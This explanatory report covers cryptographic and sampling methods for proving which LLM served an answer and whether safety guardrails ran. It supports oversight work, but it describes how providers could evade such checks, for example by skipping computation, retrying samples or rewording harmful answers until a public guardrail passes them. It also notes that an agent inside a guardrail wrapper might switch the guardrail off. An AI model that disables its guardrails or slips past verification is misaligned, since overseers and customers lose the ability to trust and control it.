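Later systems covered more of the computation or made the proofs smaller. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) combines sumcheck with logup. The software proves the computation of GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 2 from the first layer to the choice of the next token, according to its documentation. *NanoZK* (2026) makes a separate proof for each layer. A verifier can check one in 24 milliseconds, and in one comparison the proofs were about 70 times smaller than those of EZKL, an earlier tool, according to dcolley. At that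 speed, checking a 48-layer model would take a little over a second.

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a method whose final proof stays the same size however large the model is. The method produces a series of proofs, each confirming that the one before it was valid, so the customer checks only the last. The paper applies this method to a version of DeepSeek's model.

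Before FlashProve, only an open-source system called VerInf had produced proofs for a model as large as Llama 4 Maverick. It ran on a DGX Spark, an Nvidia desktop computer for developers. According to *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), a proof for 1,000 tokens took 14.3 hours to produce and filled 93.6 gigabytes. Checking it took 17.7 hours on 20 processor cores.

The table's result for Llama 3 8B comes from a 2025 preprint that does not describe its experimental set-up, as noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* points out.

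| System | Model | Hardware | Time to produce a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion weights | One A100 GPU | About 15 minutes |
| 2025 preprint | Llama 3 8B | One processor core | 150 seconds per token |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | One DGX Spark | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | One H100 GPU | 58 seconds for 1,024 tokens |

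Some of this progress comes from better hardware, since an H100 is much faster than a DGX Spark. But FlashProve's proof is also about 5,000 times smaller than VerInf's, and the hardware doesn't affect proof size.

Companies have also started to commercialize the idea. In August 2026 the start-up Attestable announced $20 million in funding and said it had made zero-knowledge proofs practical. noze reports that its system handles texts of up to 16,000 tokens and also converts matrix products to integers. Attestable describes its benchmarks, run on a single H100, as "alpha results".

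Faster methods exist for customers who can accept a weaker guarantee. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) presents a way to check a model's output in services where several computers already process a customer's data in scrambled form, so that none of them can read it. For one pass through Llama 2 7B, this method is about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method. According to the paper, its guarantees are not the same as those of a zero-knowledge proof.

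### How FlashProve works

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, the Meta model from the 2025 leaderboard dispute. The process has four steps:

1. **Commit.** The provider encodes the weights and publishes a commitment to them. This takes about 39 minutes per model and, as Pogorelec reports, covers roughly 16 million requests. Each customer downloads a little over 6 megabytes once.
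2. **Answer.** The provider's ordinary servers answer the request, so the customer doesn't have to wait for the proof.
3. **Prove.** Separate hardware takes the finished text, recomputes it in one pass and produces a proof of 18.78 megabytes.
4. **Check.** The customer checks the proof in about 17 seconds with 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds with one. This doesn't require a GPU or the weights.

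The proof is more than 10,000 times smaller than the 232 gigabytes of weights it concerns. According to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026), it relies on hash functions, which Anthropic expects to withstand quantum computers. The system aims for 128-bit security, meaning faking a proof should take roughly 2¹²⁸ steps.

Llama 4 Maverick's mixture-of-experts design reduces the amount of computation FlashProve has to prove. For each token, a mixture-of-experts layer runs a shared expert and one of 128 others, so only about 17 billion of the model's 400 billion weights are active at a time. FlashProve proves only the computation that uses those weights. It must also prove that the model chose the right expert, since otherwise a provider could always run the same one. The proof hides which expert the model chose.

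Proving several requests together also saves a lot of time. A single proof takes 58 seconds, but a batch of 24 takes about 223 seconds, or 9.3 seconds each, because the requests share some of the work of checking the commitment. The headline speed of 110 tokens per second comes from this batching. Razzaq reports that a batch of 64 was only slightly faster and that, according to Anthropic's performance guide, it is unreliable on GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory.

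### What one FlashProve proof covers

The headline speed counts every token in the 1,024-token window, including the prompt. In the main test, each proof covered only the first output token. A dishonest provider could produce a valid proof by using the claimed model for that token and a cheaper model for the rest.

So the researchers also tested proofs that checked every token of the reply. 孙 reports that this took no measurable extra time, presumably because the prover runs the model on the whole window anyway. A provider therefore has no good reason to check only one token. The speed was about 39 tokens per second, counting only those in the reply.

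Each check confirms that the token had the highest score, which is the sampling rule at temperature zero. If the clinic asks for a higher temperature, even an honest provider will sometimes return a token that didn't have the highest score, and it couldn't prove under this rule that the token was sampled correctly. The proof would have to include the random noise used for sampling. A seed shared with the customer, as in Token-DiFR, could supply that noise, but the researchers didn't test this.

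The 1,024-token limit, roughly 750 English words, covers the prompt and the reply together. The clinic's question about warfarin and ibuprofen would fit easily, but a patient's full record would not.

Because the proof arrives after the answer, it can't stop a bad answer from reaching the customer. If an attacker has taken over the provider's server, the clinic might act on false advice before the check fails. The delay matters less for records that somebody will examine later. Anthropic suggests a developer could prove that a model used at least a million tokens looking for flaws in a piece of code and found none. At 39 tokens per second, proving a million reply tokens would take one H100 about seven hours.

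Anthropic also suggests that regulators could use such proofs to check that chips were running approved models. A proof shows that the committed model did a particular piece of work, but it does not show what else the provider's chips were doing.

### What the Lean proofs cover

A proof system is useful only if it is correct. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Claude helped build FlashProve and that Claude's choices can be hard to audit. The team therefore wrote the main security arguments in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof.

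The Lean proofs establish completeness, soundness and zero knowledge for the protocol, the written rules that the provider and customer follow. They also show that a slow verifier written in Lean accepts only statements to which the soundness theorem applies. Customers would normally use a faster C++ verifier. It agreed with the Lean verifier on every test proof, but no theorem shows that it always will.

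The system exists in three versions: the technical report, the protocol in Lean and the code that runs. Pogorelec notes that Anthropic does not promise that they match. A person still has to read the Lean statements and judge whether they express the intended guarantees. Anthropic published a visual tool to help with this.

The Lean proofs don't cover the prover, the program that the provider runs. This puts the provider at more risk than the customer. A faulty prover can't get a false proof past a correct verifier, so the customer is protected. But the prover handles the secret weights, and a mistake in its masking could leak information about them in every proof. A company whose model cost billions to develop would want to audit the prover carefully before publishing any of its proofs.

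### Proving a random share of requests

FlashProve's overhead is 72 times, or 94 times under the heaviest load, compared with the same model running on vLLM, with 8-bit weights on eight H100s. One online commenter quoted by 孙 doubted that anyone would pay that much.

Hardly anyone would pay it for every answer, but a verifier can ask for proofs of a random sample. If the provider proves a share *s* of its requests and a proof costs *k* times as much as serving the request, the extra cost is *s* × *k*:

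| Share of requests proved | Extra GPU time at 72 times | Extra GPU time at 94 times |
|---|---|---|
| Every request | 7,200% | 9,400% |
| 1% | 72% | 94% |
| 0.1% | 7.2% | 9.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.72% | 0.94% |

The ratio of 72 probably overstates the overhead for a service that writes long answers. According to 孙, the comparison counted vLLM's prefill time but not its slower decoding. Suppose a third of the tokens are in the reply and writing a token costs four times as much as reading one, which is in the middle of the range *DiFR* gives. Serving the request then costs twice as much as prefill alone, and the ratio falls from 72 to 36.

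As with other spot checks, a small sample gives strong evidence. If a provider substitutes 1% of its answers, 299 random proofs have a 95% chance of exposing it. Generating those proofs would take one H100 about 46 minutes, which would add about 2.2% to the daily GPU time of a provider with a million requests a day. The verifier would have to download about 5.6 gigabytes and spend an hour and a half checking the proofs.

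The same 299 proofs would more than triple the daily GPU time of a host with only 10,000 requests a day. This host could spread the sample over a month, which would cut the extra GPU time to about 7%, but a customer might then wait weeks to learn about a substitution.

As with replay, the verifier must choose the sample after the provider has answered. FlashProve suits this because it works from the finished text, so the clinic could pick one of yesterday's answers and ask for a proof. The provider would have to keep its records until then. The clinic would have to treat a missing proof as a failed one, because a provider that had used a cheaper model couldn't make a false proof but might blame a technical fault for not sending one.

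A customer who already holds the weights can get similar evidence from replay, which takes about as much compute as prefill. Zero-knowledge proofs are more useful for closed models, where customers would otherwise have to trust a hardware manufacturer or an auditor with access to the weights.

### The integer model and the served model

FlashProve proved a different version of Llama 4 Maverick from the one vLLM was running in the comparison. FlashProve used a public 4-bit copy converted to integers, while vLLM used 8-bit floating-point weights. The two versions round differently, so they will sometimes choose different tokens.

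Even small differences between the integer model and the served model would cause an honest provider to fail. Suppose they agree on 99% of tokens and the disagreements are independent. The chance that they agree on all 300 tokens of an answer is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the provider would fail to prove about 19 in 20 genuine answers. With 99.9% agreement, it would still fail on about a quarter of them. The verifier couldn't distinguish these failures from substitution.

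The provider could avoid this by serving the integer model itself, so that the proof covers exactly what the customer gets. Replay would also become exact, because integers add up to the same total in any order and answers would no longer depend on how busy the server was. But the provider would have to make sure that the integer model was as good as the one it replaced, and rewrite serving software that engineers have spent years tuning for floating-point numbers.

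The verifier could instead tolerate small differences. The proof might show that each token's score was within some margin of the top score in the integer model, much as Token-DiFR allows for rounding. Honest answers would then usually pass, but answers from a copy that is slightly cheaper to run might pass too, and the proof would lose some of the certainty that justifies the computation it requires. Proofs that check only samples of the computation involve a similar compromise.

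The customer also has to know which model the commitment stands for. With an open-weight model, an auditor can convert the published weights in the same way and recompute the commitment if the host reveals its random string. Nobody outside the company can do this for a closed model. If a safety evaluator tested the usual floating-point version before release, a later proof about the integer version would not show that customers are getting the tested model. The evaluator would need to test the integer version as well, or watch the company convert the tested checkpoint and record the resulting commitment in its report.

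## Can partial proofs cover a model as it normally runs?

Partial proofs can in principle cover a model as it normally runs, if the verifier accepts a weaker guarantee. FlashProve proves every step of a whole-number copy of the model. A provider could instead record the computation its servers did, commit to the record and prove only randomly chosen pieces. This would show the verifier that most of the computation was right, but not that all of it was. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes the most complete version built so far. It works with ordinary floating-point serving, but sampling hasn't yet made it fast. Its fastest proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took more than nine minutes, whereas FlashProve needs 58 seconds for a model with 400 billion, though on a different GPU.

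### Commit first, sample afterwards

The provider must commit to its record before anyone knows which pieces it will have to prove. Otherwise, it could compute those pieces properly and fake the rest.

In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) tested partial proofs on Llama 2 70B. They divided the computation into 163 chunks, committed to the values passed between them, and proved five of the chunks. Two of the five tied the committed values to the question and the answer, and the other three were chosen at random from the remaining 161. The proof took 21 minutes on ordinary processors. On a smaller model, proving seven of 47 chunks took 22% of the time needed to prove all 47.

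If exactly one of the 161 chunks is wrong, a sample of three has a 3/161 (1.9%) chance of including it. It would take 160 independent audits to have a 95% chance of finding it. But faking one chunk saves very little computation. If a provider used a less demanding model for every chunk, nearly all of them would be wrong, so checking three would probably expose the substitution.

If the provider derives the sample by hashing its own commitments, as in the Fiat–Shamir method, it can also change a faked value slightly and hash again until the sample misses the fake. On GPT-2, each try took Lim and Yong 12.5 milliseconds. With one bad chunk in the 70B set-up, the provider would need 1.02 tries on average. Lim and Yong therefore want someone else to supply the random challenge after the provider has registered a single commitment for the request.

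The system still proves the computation of a whole-number copy of the model. In the small model's case, the copy's next token matched the floating-point original's only 85% of the time. The system also doesn't hide the weights.

### Following a path through the network

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, don't prove the arithmetic at all. The provider reveals a few of the numbers, and the verifier redoes the sums. In a simple neural network, each neuron's activation is

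*a*ⱼ = φ(Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*a*ᵢ)

where the *a*ᵢ are the activations of the neurons that feed into it, the *w*ᵢⱼ are weights, and φ is a fixed function. The check has four steps:

1. The provider, which has already published a commitment to the weights, commits to every activation it computed for the request.
2. The verifier picks a random neuron in the output layer.
3. The provider reveals that neuron's activation, the activations that feed into it and the weights between them. The verifier checks that they satisfy the formula.
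4. The verifier picks one of the feeding neurons at random and repeats step 3, continuing until it reaches the input, which it already knows.

Checking isolated neurons works less well than checking paths, because related models compute nearly the same values in their early layers. Many of the checks would fall in those layers and reveal little difference. A path always passes through the late layers, where the models differ most.

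The method depends on trace separation, the property that models that give different answers also have different activations. If a substitute's activations happened to fit the claimed model's weights, every check would pass. No theorem guarantees trace separation, so Anchuri and colleagues tested it.

They trained two copies of ResNet-18, an image classifier, one to tell dogs from cats and the other to tell dogs from squirrels. They then followed 50 random paths for each of 3,522 dog pictures that both copies had classified correctly. The average difference along a path was never below 0.070. They also compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 25 texts. The average difference grew from about 0.013 in the first of the model's 32 blocks to 0.267 in the last.

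This is good evidence that the traces differ, but weaker evidence that a path would expose the substitute. The experiments compare the claimed model's true activations with those it would compute from the substitute's previous layer. A verifier can't make this comparison without running the claimed model, so it checks only whether the provider's numbers are consistent with each other. If a provider faked one layer and computed the rest with the claimed weights, the later layers could differ a lot from the true ones and still pass every check.

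A provider could also alter a single neuron in a layer of 4,096, which a random path would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of selecting. Anchuri and colleagues tried several ways of forging a trace for Llama 2 7B and found none that worked, but they leave security against arbitrary cheating as an open problem.

The main advantage of partial proofs is speed. On the same computer, zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to produce a proof for Llama 2 7B, while committing to the trace took 5.8 milliseconds, not counting the time to run the model. Revealing each value added a small fraction of a millisecond. The partial proof is larger than zkLLM's, at 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes, and it exposes real weights, so a closed-weight developer would reveal more of its model with every audit.

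### A rounding limit for each operation

Even an honest provider's floating-point results rarely match a recomputation exactly, so a verifier has to decide how much error to allow. Song, an independent researcher whose project is separate from Anthropic's, sets an error limit for each operation.

The provider publishes a single commitment to the weights in the format it serves, the hidden instructions, the sampling rule with its secret key, and the rounding limits. This could cover the first three of the five claims a provider might make. The servers then answer requests in floating point while extra code records the inputs and outputs of the main operations. Afterwards, a separate program commits to the record and proves a random sample of it in zero knowledge.

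The proof recomputes each sampled operation from the inputs the server used. Rounding errors from earlier operations are already in those inputs, so they don't build up in the comparison. When Song compared whole layers instead, the error limits became so wide that the check was meaningless.

The limit also has to depend on the size of the numbers going into the operation, so Song's limits grow with them. Suppose an operation subtracts 999 from 1,000, and each number may be off by one part in 256, as in a common 16-bit format. The combined error could reach about 7.8, although the exact answer is 1, so a limit of 5% of the answer would reject honest work.

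False rejections would also weaken secrecy. If rounding sometimes caused an honest proof to fail, each failure would reveal something about the model's hidden activations, and an attacker could collect this information by sending many requests.

The committed key generates the random noise used in sampling, so the proof works at temperatures above zero. As in Token-DiFR, checking the tokens against that noise also exposes a provider that writes the answer with a small model and then runs the large model over it.

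Small permitted errors could still add up. Lim and Yong cite a result by Zamir, who constructed networks in which small deviations at each layer steer the final output. Song doesn't guarantee that two runs within the error limits will produce the same text.

### How many samples are enough?

Song samples from three pools: computation on the input, computation for the generated tokens, and the choice of each token. With a single pool, few samples would come from a 500-token answer to a 10,000-token prompt, because generating the answer would be only about 5% of the work. A provider could then generate the whole answer with a cheap model.

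Let σ be the threshold, meaning the share of bad work in a pool that the proof should rule out. If at least that share is bad, *k* random samples all miss it with probability at most (1 − σ)ᵏ. The provider can retry by changing a random value in its commitment, so Song multiplies this by the number of attempts, *Q*:

*Q* × (1 − σ)ᵏ

With a threshold of one half, 105 samples and 2⁶⁴ attempts over the life of the service, this comes to 2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹. Song reserves the same amount for all the other ways the proof could go wrong, for a total of 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion.

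0.9ᵏ must fall to about 2⁻¹⁰⁵ for a threshold of 0.1. This gives *k* = 105 × ln 2 / −ln 0.9, which rounds up to 691.

| Threshold | Samples per pool | Samples in all three pools | Approximate proving cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 105 | 315 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 205 | 615 | 1.95 times |
| 0.2 | 327 | 981 | 3.1 times |
| 0.1 | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6 times |

Retrying becomes much harder if the customer or an auditor supplies a random seed after the provider has committed. In that case, Song uses 51 samples per pool and accepts a chance of 2⁻²⁰ over 2³⁰ attempts.

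### What a threshold of one half lets through

Song writes that a provider could skip just under half the work in a pool, or replace just under half the tokens, on every response and still be accepted. The formal guarantee doesn't rule this out, but the actual check is stricter because it rejects the proof if any sample is bad. A provider with 49% bad work in one pool would have about a 2⁻¹⁰² chance of passing on a single try.

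Sampling is weakest when only a small share of the work is bad. If 10% of the work in one pool were bad, a provider would need about 64,000 tries on average to get a sample that missed it. That would take about 13 minutes at 12.5 milliseconds per try, the speed Lim and Yong measured in their own system. If 1% were bad, three tries would usually be enough.

A change to a single word is even harder to detect. If the provider changed one token in a 300-token answer to the clinic, perhaps turning "avoid" into "take", 105 samples would miss the change 70% of the time. Song says the system doesn't aim to prevent such changes.

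The threshold also counts only computation that breaks a rounding limit, so Song measured how much broke it under different kinds of cheating. With a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-0.6B, 68% of the computation did, which was all of the quantized part. With another model of similar size, the share was 82%.

A provider could skip a layer and report its inputs as zeros. Zero times any weight is zero, so all of the layer's multiplications would pass the check. In a test that skipped every other layer this way, the check counted only about 0.01% of the work as bad, although the provider had skipped 38% of it. Song solves this by counting an operation as bad if anything in the few steps leading to it is bad, which raises the share counted as bad to at least 38%.

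Two ways to save computation remain:

- **Skipping weak attention.** In a long text, many earlier tokens have so little influence that ignoring them changes the result by less than the rounding limit. On Qwen3-4B, a provider that knew which tokens to ignore could save 12–15% of the computation at 4,096 tokens and 52–55% at 32,768. Recording one more number for each attention calculation lowers the second figure to 33–37%. A real provider would have to guess which tokens to ignore, so it would probably save less.
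- **Erasing the prompt's internal state.** A provider could set the activations for earlier tokens to zero after the first few layers and keep everything afterwards consistent. Song estimates that this could save about 70% of the work on the prompt while only about 4% counted as bad. A provider would need roughly 70 tries to get past the sample. Nobody has measured what this would do to the answers, and Song leaves it outside the system's scope.

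### What Song measured

| Test | Model and GPU | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding limits on honest runs | Two models with about 1 billion weights or fewer, RTX 4070 Ti SUPER | No false rejections in 392,928 blocks |
| Rounding limits on matrix multiplications and experts | Five models with up to 30 billion weights, RTX 6000D | No false rejections in 1.85 million blocks |
| Proof with 315 samples | Qwen3-0.6B, RTX 4070 Ti SUPER | 65 minutes to produce, 12 seconds to check |
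| Proof with 153 samples and an outside seed | Qwen3-0.6B, RTX 6000D | 9.5 minutes to produce, 11 seconds to check |
| Proof with six samples | Qwen3-4B, RTX 6000D | 4.5 minutes to produce, 7 seconds to check |

The first two tests compared recorded values with the limits and didn't produce proofs. Their results also depended on PyTorch's settings. Under the defaults, 2,268 of 3,024 honest results in one test exceeded the limits, by up to 31 times. An honest provider using those defaults would have failed the test without knowing why.

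The provider therefore has to change its serving software a little. On Qwen3-0.6B, switching to compliant arithmetic reduced output by 1% to 3%. Recording the computation on Qwen3-4B reduced it by a further 1% to 13%, with the largest losses on long prompts and large batches.

The 315-sample proof took about 1,000 times as long as generating the answer, and the 153-sample proof took about 100 times as long. These ratios are for one request at a time on one GPU, so they aren't directly comparable with FlashProve's ratio of 72, whose baseline is a busy eight-GPU server. The 315-sample proof also traced inputs back only one step, although the design specifies three. Song suggests proving at most 1% of responses for now.

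Song's overhead figures for long texts and for models with 70 billion weights or more are estimates. A test on a model with 30 billion weights covered only part of the computation, revealed some of the weights and didn't tie the result to the served answer. Song hasn't yet proved that the faster version doesn't leak secret information, or set rounding limits for some newer types of attention.

### Hiding test tokens in private requests

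*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* describes checks for services where several computers process a request in scrambled form. Each computer holds only a share of the request, so the customer can hide tests in it.

The customer mixes three test tokens into the prompt at random positions and arranges the attention so that they don't affect the real text. A trusted party has already computed the logits the claimed model should give for those tokens. The provider can't tell which tokens are tests, so it can't run the genuine model only on them.

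In tests on Llama and Qwen models, running the same tokens in different batch sizes changed the logits by a total of at most 10.91. Altering the model changed them by at least 471, the result of one step of further training. A cut-off of 15 to 20 would easily separate the two kinds of change.

The provider could still skip some of the tokens. With 128 real tokens and three tests, skipping one at random would go unnoticed 98% of the time, and skipping half would go unnoticed about one time in eight. A second version of the method therefore adds one of 100 noise patterns to every real token. The customer uses a small trained program to recover the pattern from the output. A provider that skipped a token would have to guess the pattern, with a 1 in 100 chance of being right.

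The program recovers the pattern about 99% of the time. If its errors were independent, an honest provider would pass a strict check of all 128 positions only 28% of the time. The customer could allow a few mismatches, but then the provider could skip a few tokens.

Generating 100 tokens with Llama 2 7B this way took 38 minutes, compared with about ten hours for zkLLM. Protecting privacy takes nearly all of those 38 minutes, so this is a quick way to add verification only for customers who already accept that delay, as the clinic might if it is sending patient records. The method also assumes public weights, and it fails if all the computers holding shares work together.

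### Certainty, a bound or a deterrent

The right method depends on whether the verifier cares about one answer or the whole service.

| Method | What the verifier learns | Are the weights secret? |
|---|---|---|
| FlashProve, with every token checked | This answer came from the committed whole-number model | Yes |
| Song | Bad work in this answer was below a threshold | Yes, by design |
| Lim and Yong | The sampled chunks were correct | No |
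| Anchuri and colleagues | The numbers along one path fit the claimed weights | No |

If the clinic disputes a single answer about warfarin, only a full proof can rule out that a word was changed. A bound would show that a different model didn't do most of the computation, which may be enough for a billing dispute.

The two methods that need less computation work mainly as deterrents, because a provider that cheats regularly will eventually fail a check. In Lim and Yong's 70B set-up, the penalty for faking one chunk must be at least 54 times the provider's gain to deter it, or 537 times if the verifier audits only one request in ten. Lim and Yong also show that twelve requests can share one proof, which cuts the proving time per request by a factor of 6.5. But those twelve requests also share one random sample, so the verifier gets only one chance to catch the provider.

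An auditor checking whether the tested checkpoint is in service might miss a lightly retrained one, which could stay within the rounding limit at every operation even if its answers to a few dangerous questions had changed. Comparing the final logits may be more sensitive, since the hidden test tokens detected a single step of further training by a wide margin.

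## Can a provider show that its safety measures are running?

A provider can show that a filter is running if the filter's code is public. Trusted hardware can sign a statement that the filter ran on a particular answer, and in one working prototype this made responses about a third slower. A provider can also commit to its hidden instructions without revealing them. It is harder to show that a secret classifier is running, because publishing it would help people get around it. These proofs can show that a safety measure ran, but not that it works.

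Proving which weights a provider is serving does not show that its safety measures are running, because the same weights can behave differently under different hidden instructions, and the filters are separate software.

### The same model through different interfaces

Companies often offer the same model in an app and through a developer interface, and the safeguards can differ. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots on voters' questions. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots' Voting Errors Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's reporting, reports that in October 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong about one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten.

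McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that Anthropic responded to a nonprofit's test of Claude by saying some safeguards may have been inactive, because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the website. If that's right, either the missing safeguards weren't the main problem or the website's safeguards didn't help much. An outsider can't tell which, because Claude's answers don't come with a record of which safeguards were active.

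Web search may be one of the differences. Anthropic says that Claude's training data stops at a fixed date and that Claude can look up recent information only when search is enabled. The company used more than 600 prompts about the midterms to test whether Claude searched when it needed to. Those results don't apply to a developer's product with search switched off, where a model with the same weights might give a voter registration deadline from an earlier election.

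Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that companies gave similar explanations in 2024. Representatives of Meta and Google said they expected the consumer versions of their chatbots to best reflect their work on voting information. Anthropic's representative said the company's election safeguards would reach the Claude chatbot first, and that it hoped to improve the developer interface later.

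Safeguards can also depend on the account, since Anthropic lets some users access models without the usual output classifiers.

### Exists, ran, works

A provider that says "we have a filter for dangerous biology questions" could be making any of these claims:

1. the filter exists;
2. it ran on this answer;
3. it works, meaning that it catches most of what it should without blocking much else.

Anthropic's own records show that a provider can deploy a safety measure without running it on all its traffic. In May 2025 the company began deploying models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude's answers. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that roughly 50,000 people had this unfiltered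 access and generated about 133 million exchanges.

The cause was a flag intended only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the company had no record that might have alerted it. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors and its own teams had typed on those platforms. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had written 757 of them, and all but 62 of the remaining 440 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards.

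A hash of the filter's file would have been correct every day of those eleven months, because the fault was in the rule that decided which traffic the filter saw. Anthropic's main worry was that similar gaps might exist elsewhere, and thezvi agrees in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Thezvi adds that if somebody claimed to have beaten the classifiers, there would be a good chance that they had found a route around them rather than a prompt that fooled them.

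### Proving that a public guardrail ran

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system for the second claim. They consider a developer who runs an AI agent, a model that can use tools, as an online service. The developer says that a well-known public guardrail checks the agent but wants to keep the agent's own instructions private. The system works like this:

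1. The developer puts the guardrail in a wrapper, a program with public source code that handles everything going into and out of the agent, including its tool calls.
2. A trusted execution environment (TEE) loads the wrapper and records its hash, the measurement *m*.
3. The wrapper loads the private agent. The measurement doesn't cover the agent, so the developer can change it without changing *m*.
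4. A user sends a question *x*, and the agent produces an answer *r* under the guardrail's supervision.
5. The hardware signs a statement that contains *m* and *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*).
6. The user checks the signature, compares *m* with the value expected from the public code, and hashes the question and answer to check *d*.

If all three checks pass, the user knows that this answer came from a program that applies the guardrail. The attestable audits described earlier tie a certificate to one tested model, but here the developer can change the agent without repeating an audit, as long as the guardrail stays the same.

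Jin and colleagues tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using GPT-5.1 as the underlying model and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves as the TEE. The two guardrails they tested were Llama Guard 3, a model with eight billion weights that labels text as safe or unsafe, and Loki, a fact-checker that searches the web for evidence about each claim in an answer.

They then attacked their own system by changing a line of the guardrail's code in ten trials, a random byte of the signed statement in 100, and the answer shown to the user in another 100. The user's checks caught every change. This confirms that the software was built correctly, but it isn't very surprising, since all three attacks alter something that the hashes or the signature cover.

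The TEE slowed each step by 25% to 38%:

| Step | Without the TEE | With the TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard check | 0.42 seconds | 0.55 seconds | 30% |
| Writing the answer, safety test | 2.05 seconds | 2.83 seconds | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 15.96 seconds | 20.41 seconds | 28% |
| Writing the answer, factuality test | 1.93 seconds | 2.41 seconds | 25% |

Jin and colleagues give the average as 34%, which matches the two rows from the safety test, but all four rows average 30%. Producing the signed statement takes another tenth of a second, and checking it takes five milliseconds. The choice of guardrail affects the delay far more than the TEE does, since the fact-checker takes 16 seconds even without a TEE.

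The machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour, up from about 1 cent to 19 cents, because the whole guardrail and its operating system have to fit in the protected memory. That raises the monthly cost from roughly $8 to $140, which a company would hardly notice but a hobbyist running a free bot might. The ratio would probably be lower for a service that already needed a large machine, because this comparison is between a very small ordinary machine and a much larger one.

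### Why it isn't proof of safety

Llama Guard made many mistakes in these tests. Of the messages it flagged as unsafe, 59% really were (its precision), and it caught 54% of the unsafe messages (its recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, was

2 × 0.59 × 0.54 / (0.59 + 0.54) = 0.56

A user could therefore receive an unsafe answer along with a valid statement that the guardrail had checked it. Jin and colleagues write that their system "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety".

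Because the guardrail has to be public for users to check its measurement, a dishonest developer can run a private copy and reword a harmful answer until it passes. If each rewording independently had a 46% chance of passing, at least one of five would pass about 95% of the time (1 − 0.54⁵). Real rewordings aren't independent, but a determined developer also wouldn't choose them at random. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent set up to get misleading advice past the guardrail and then show users the proof.

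The wrapper may also have flaws. The agent runs inside the same protected area without being measured, so if it can execute commands there, it might switch the guardrail off. Jin and colleagues suggest letting the developer add only text, such as prompts, and no executable code.

The prototype also depends on outside services. It called Llama Guard through OpenRouter, the gateway from the clinic example, so the signed statement covered the code that sent the request but not the model that processed it. A host could have served a 4-bit copy of Llama Guard, or a different model, without changing the measurement. Jin and colleagues leave it to the user to decide whether to trust such services. Running the guardrail model inside the TEE would avoid the problem but require a larger machine or a GPU with its own protection.

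In a demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, a user asked whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new cryptocurrency, and the agent attached a statement to its answer. This version hashed only the answer, not the question, so the statement for an answer such as "Yes, that is safe" would be equally valid under a different question.

The system would be useful to the clinic if the guardrail were good and the clinic's software rejected answers without a valid statement. Jin and colleagues expect most users to rely on researchers and other experts to judge which public guardrails are good enough.

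### Publishing the hidden instructions

A provider can also use the system prompt to try to make a model safer or change its behaviour in other ways. The simplest way to be open about a system prompt is to publish it.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Grok then kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. According to Neowin, xAI said the change was unauthorised and had circumvented its review process, but did not disclose who made it. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so that the public could comment on every change. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI also promised stricter internal checks and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

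Publishing a chatbot's system prompt lets outsiders criticise it and compare it with the chatbot's behaviour, but doesn't show that the servers use the published text. An employee who can change the live prompt without review can leave the public copy unchanged, so publication alone would not have exposed the 14 May change to Grok's prompt. Grok also questioned the historical consensus on the number of people killed in the Holocaust, and The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI did not clarify whether the same change was responsible.

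### Testing for hidden instructions

If the weights are public, a verifier can run a reference implementation with the published prompt and compare it with the provider's service. The tests that detect a swapped model work for this comparison because they are also sensitive to a different prompt.

These tests detect drastic changes well. When Zhu and colleagues tried instructions to ignore safety training, even the older MMD test scored at least 0.75 out of a possible 1. Narrow instructions are much harder to detect. A hidden line such as "if anyone asks about painkillers, recommend our sponsor's brand" would affect almost none of the answers in a general test, so the clinic would have to ask about painkillers to find it.

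When a model's weights are closed, outsiders can only look for changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) proposes sending the same short prompt repeatedly and watching the log probabilities for a single token of the reply. Like other tests for change, the method can't distinguish a new system prompt from further training or new serving software. Earlier work cited in the paper used log probabilities to reconstruct the text a model had received, so a provider with secret instructions has a reason to withhold log probabilities.

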